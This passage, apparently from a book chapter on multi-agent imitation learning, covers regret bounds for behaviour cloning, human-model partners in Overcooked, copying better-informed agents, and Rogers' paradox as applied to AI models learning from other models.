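3. On the side road, the expert would recommend an action to agent 2 that makes agent 1's detour pointless.
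4. The imitator has no data about the side road and recommends a different action to agent 2. Agent 1 can now reach a stretch that pays 1 per step.

The expert's regret is 0 and the imitator's is H − 2, or 18 in a game of 20 steps. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because obedient agents never take the side road. (Both agents receive the same reward in this game, so the detour would harm nobody. With mixed interests, one agent's detour could come at the other's expense.)

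Matching value and matching regret are equivalent for a single agent. The difficulty arises only in groups, where the other agents' responses determine whether an agent gains by deviating. Letting the imitator practise in the environment does not solve the problem, because the imitator still does not learn what the expert would have recommended.

Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms for getting the missing information. *BLADES* simulates deviations and asks the expert what it would recommend in the resulting situations. *MALICE* is for cases where nobody can ask the expert but the demonstrations visit every state at least occasionally. It gives more weight to rare states that a deviating agent would reach. The bound on excess regret for plain cloning contains a factor of 1/β, where β is the fraction of the demonstrations made up by the rarest state. This factor is 100 when β is 1 per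 cent, and MALICE's bound does not have it. Tang and colleagues proved these results but did not test either algorithm.

### Human models in Overcooked

Imitation can also supply a partner to train with. Cross-play tests show that agents that train together can develop habits that suit only each other. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) wanted agents that could work with people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, they created a version of the kitchen game Overcooked in which two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it for 20 points.

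They explain why self-play is less of a problem in competitive games. If an agent expects perfect play and its opponent makes a mistake, the agent earns more than it expected. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake means both earn less. In one of their examples, an agent relies on its partner to choose the best option, worth 8, and gets 1 when the partner does something else.

For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between people and used behaviour cloning to build a model of a human player. They then used PPO to train an agent with this model as its partner. A second human model, cloned from separate recordings, served as the test partner. Agents trained by self-play did very well with each other but much worse with the test partner, often no better than a clone that acted like a human. The agent trained with the human model did best with the test partner. The clone's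 weaker result makes sense because a good partner often has to do something different from what the human is doing.

In a study with 60 people, the agent trained with the human model did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, possibly because people adapted to the self-play agents' habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, self-play agents kept moving in one direction and colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model took the shorter route when it was carrying a plate to a pot, but adapted to the person's route when it was carrying onions.

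The quality of the human model matters. Training with the clone brought no clear benefit in the two kitchens where it modelled human play poorly. The clone also never adapts to its partner, so the agent could not learn to use people's ability to adapt. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their results could instead be explained by the clone's erratic play preparing the agent for more situations. They consider this unlikely because agents trained with a varied population had the same problems as self-play agents.

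Later work used more varied partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions scored higher with these people than an expert human partner did, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045).

An agent trained with partners that follow varied conventions can still fail when people want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose training partners had all made onion soup. When a human player started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and made it worthless. The human's goal was clear from their moves, but training had never required the agent to infer what a partner wanted. The study recommends training with partners that have different preferences, including ones that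 earn fewer points.

### Copying a better-informed agent

Copying is unsuitable when agents need different roles, as are the identical policies discussed in the section on shared networks. It can also fail when the watched agent has information the learner lacks. Suppose only the expert can see which of two boxes contains food. In the recordings, the expert chooses each box half the time, for no reason the learner can detect. A learner that copies the expert therefore chooses at random and finds the food half the time, although the expert always found it.

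A learner that can watch the expert live can do much better by waiting and then going to the same box. Hidden knowledge therefore makes live observation more useful, even though it makes recordings less useful. Ndousse and colleagues cite an earlier study by Borsa and colleagues in which novices beat solitary learners only when the experts used information that the novices lacked.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* gives a theoretical reason. If a tabular Q-learner sees the full state and the expert does not affect its rewards, the state already contains everything the Q-values depend on, so reward alone cannot teach the learner to pay attention to the expert. This is consistent with the results of Price and Boutilier, whose observers also used tables and saw the full state, because their algorithm specifies how the observer uses the mentor's moves instead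 of leaving this to be learned from reward.

### Rogers' paradox

Copying also depends on someone having found out what works. In Alan Rogers's 1988 model, as described in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), the best behaviour changes with probability u per generation. An individual learner always finds the current best behaviour, at a cost c. A copier avoids this cost by imitating a random member of the previous generation, so it is right only if that member was right and the best behaviour has not changed since.

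Let correct behaviour be worth 1, so that an individual learner earns 1 − c. If a share x of the population copies, and a copier is right with probability p, then in the long run

$$p=(1-u)\,(1-x+xp)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{(1-u)(1-x)}{1-(1-u)x}$$

With u = 0.1 and c = 0.3, this gives:

| Share of copiers | Copier earns | Individual learner earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
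| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Rare copiers do well because nearly everyone they copy has learned from the world directly. Copying therefore spreads, but each additional copier makes it more likely that others will copy something outdated. Copying stops spreading when 74 per cent of the population are copiers. Copiers and individual learners then both earn 0.70, the same as everyone would earn if nobody copied. This is *Rogers' paradox*: low-effort copying spreads but leaves the population no better off. The population would do better with 50 per cent copiers, but at that point each individual learner could still gain by switching to copying.

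The novices in Goal Cycle resemble Rogers' rare copiers, because the experts incurred the penalties for exploring. If every agent waited for another to find the order, none would find it.

One reply is that real learners do not copy blindly. Enquist and colleagues proposed a *critical* learner in 2007, which copies first, checks whether the behaviour works and learns for itself only if it does not. If everyone does this and checking is free and reliable, a learner pays the cost c only when the world has changed. The average payoff is then

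$$1-uc = 1-0.1\times0.3=0.97$$

compared with 0.70 before. Critical learning remains better than individual learning as long as a check costs less than 0.27. The reply is convincing for tasks where an agent can quickly tell whether a copied behaviour works, but less so where a bad choice shows its effects late or does damage at once.

Choosing whom to copy is less certain to help. *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning strategies* (2023) reports that copying the most successful individuals, or only individual learners, did not remove the paradox, and that the effect of other changes depends on the model's parameters. However, in 2010 Rendell and colleagues described a tournament between learning strategies in which the successful entries copied most of the time and did it well.

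*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) applies the model to people who learn from AI systems that have learned from people. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) simulates this case with several AI systems. In the simulation, directing each learner to a suitable agent greatly improved the population's performance and removed the paradox. Directing learners this way requires knowing which agent is worth learning from.

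*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* treats training one AI model on another's output as copying too, and says knowledge can be lost in two ways: the model may copy something true inaccurately, or accurately copy something that is no longer true. More accurate copying prevents only the first kind of loss. The DeepMind agent that repeated its expert's wrong route had copied the route accurately. It had the information to check the route, since each wrong goal reduced its reward by 1, but its experts had been nearly perfect, so it had never had a reason to doubt them.
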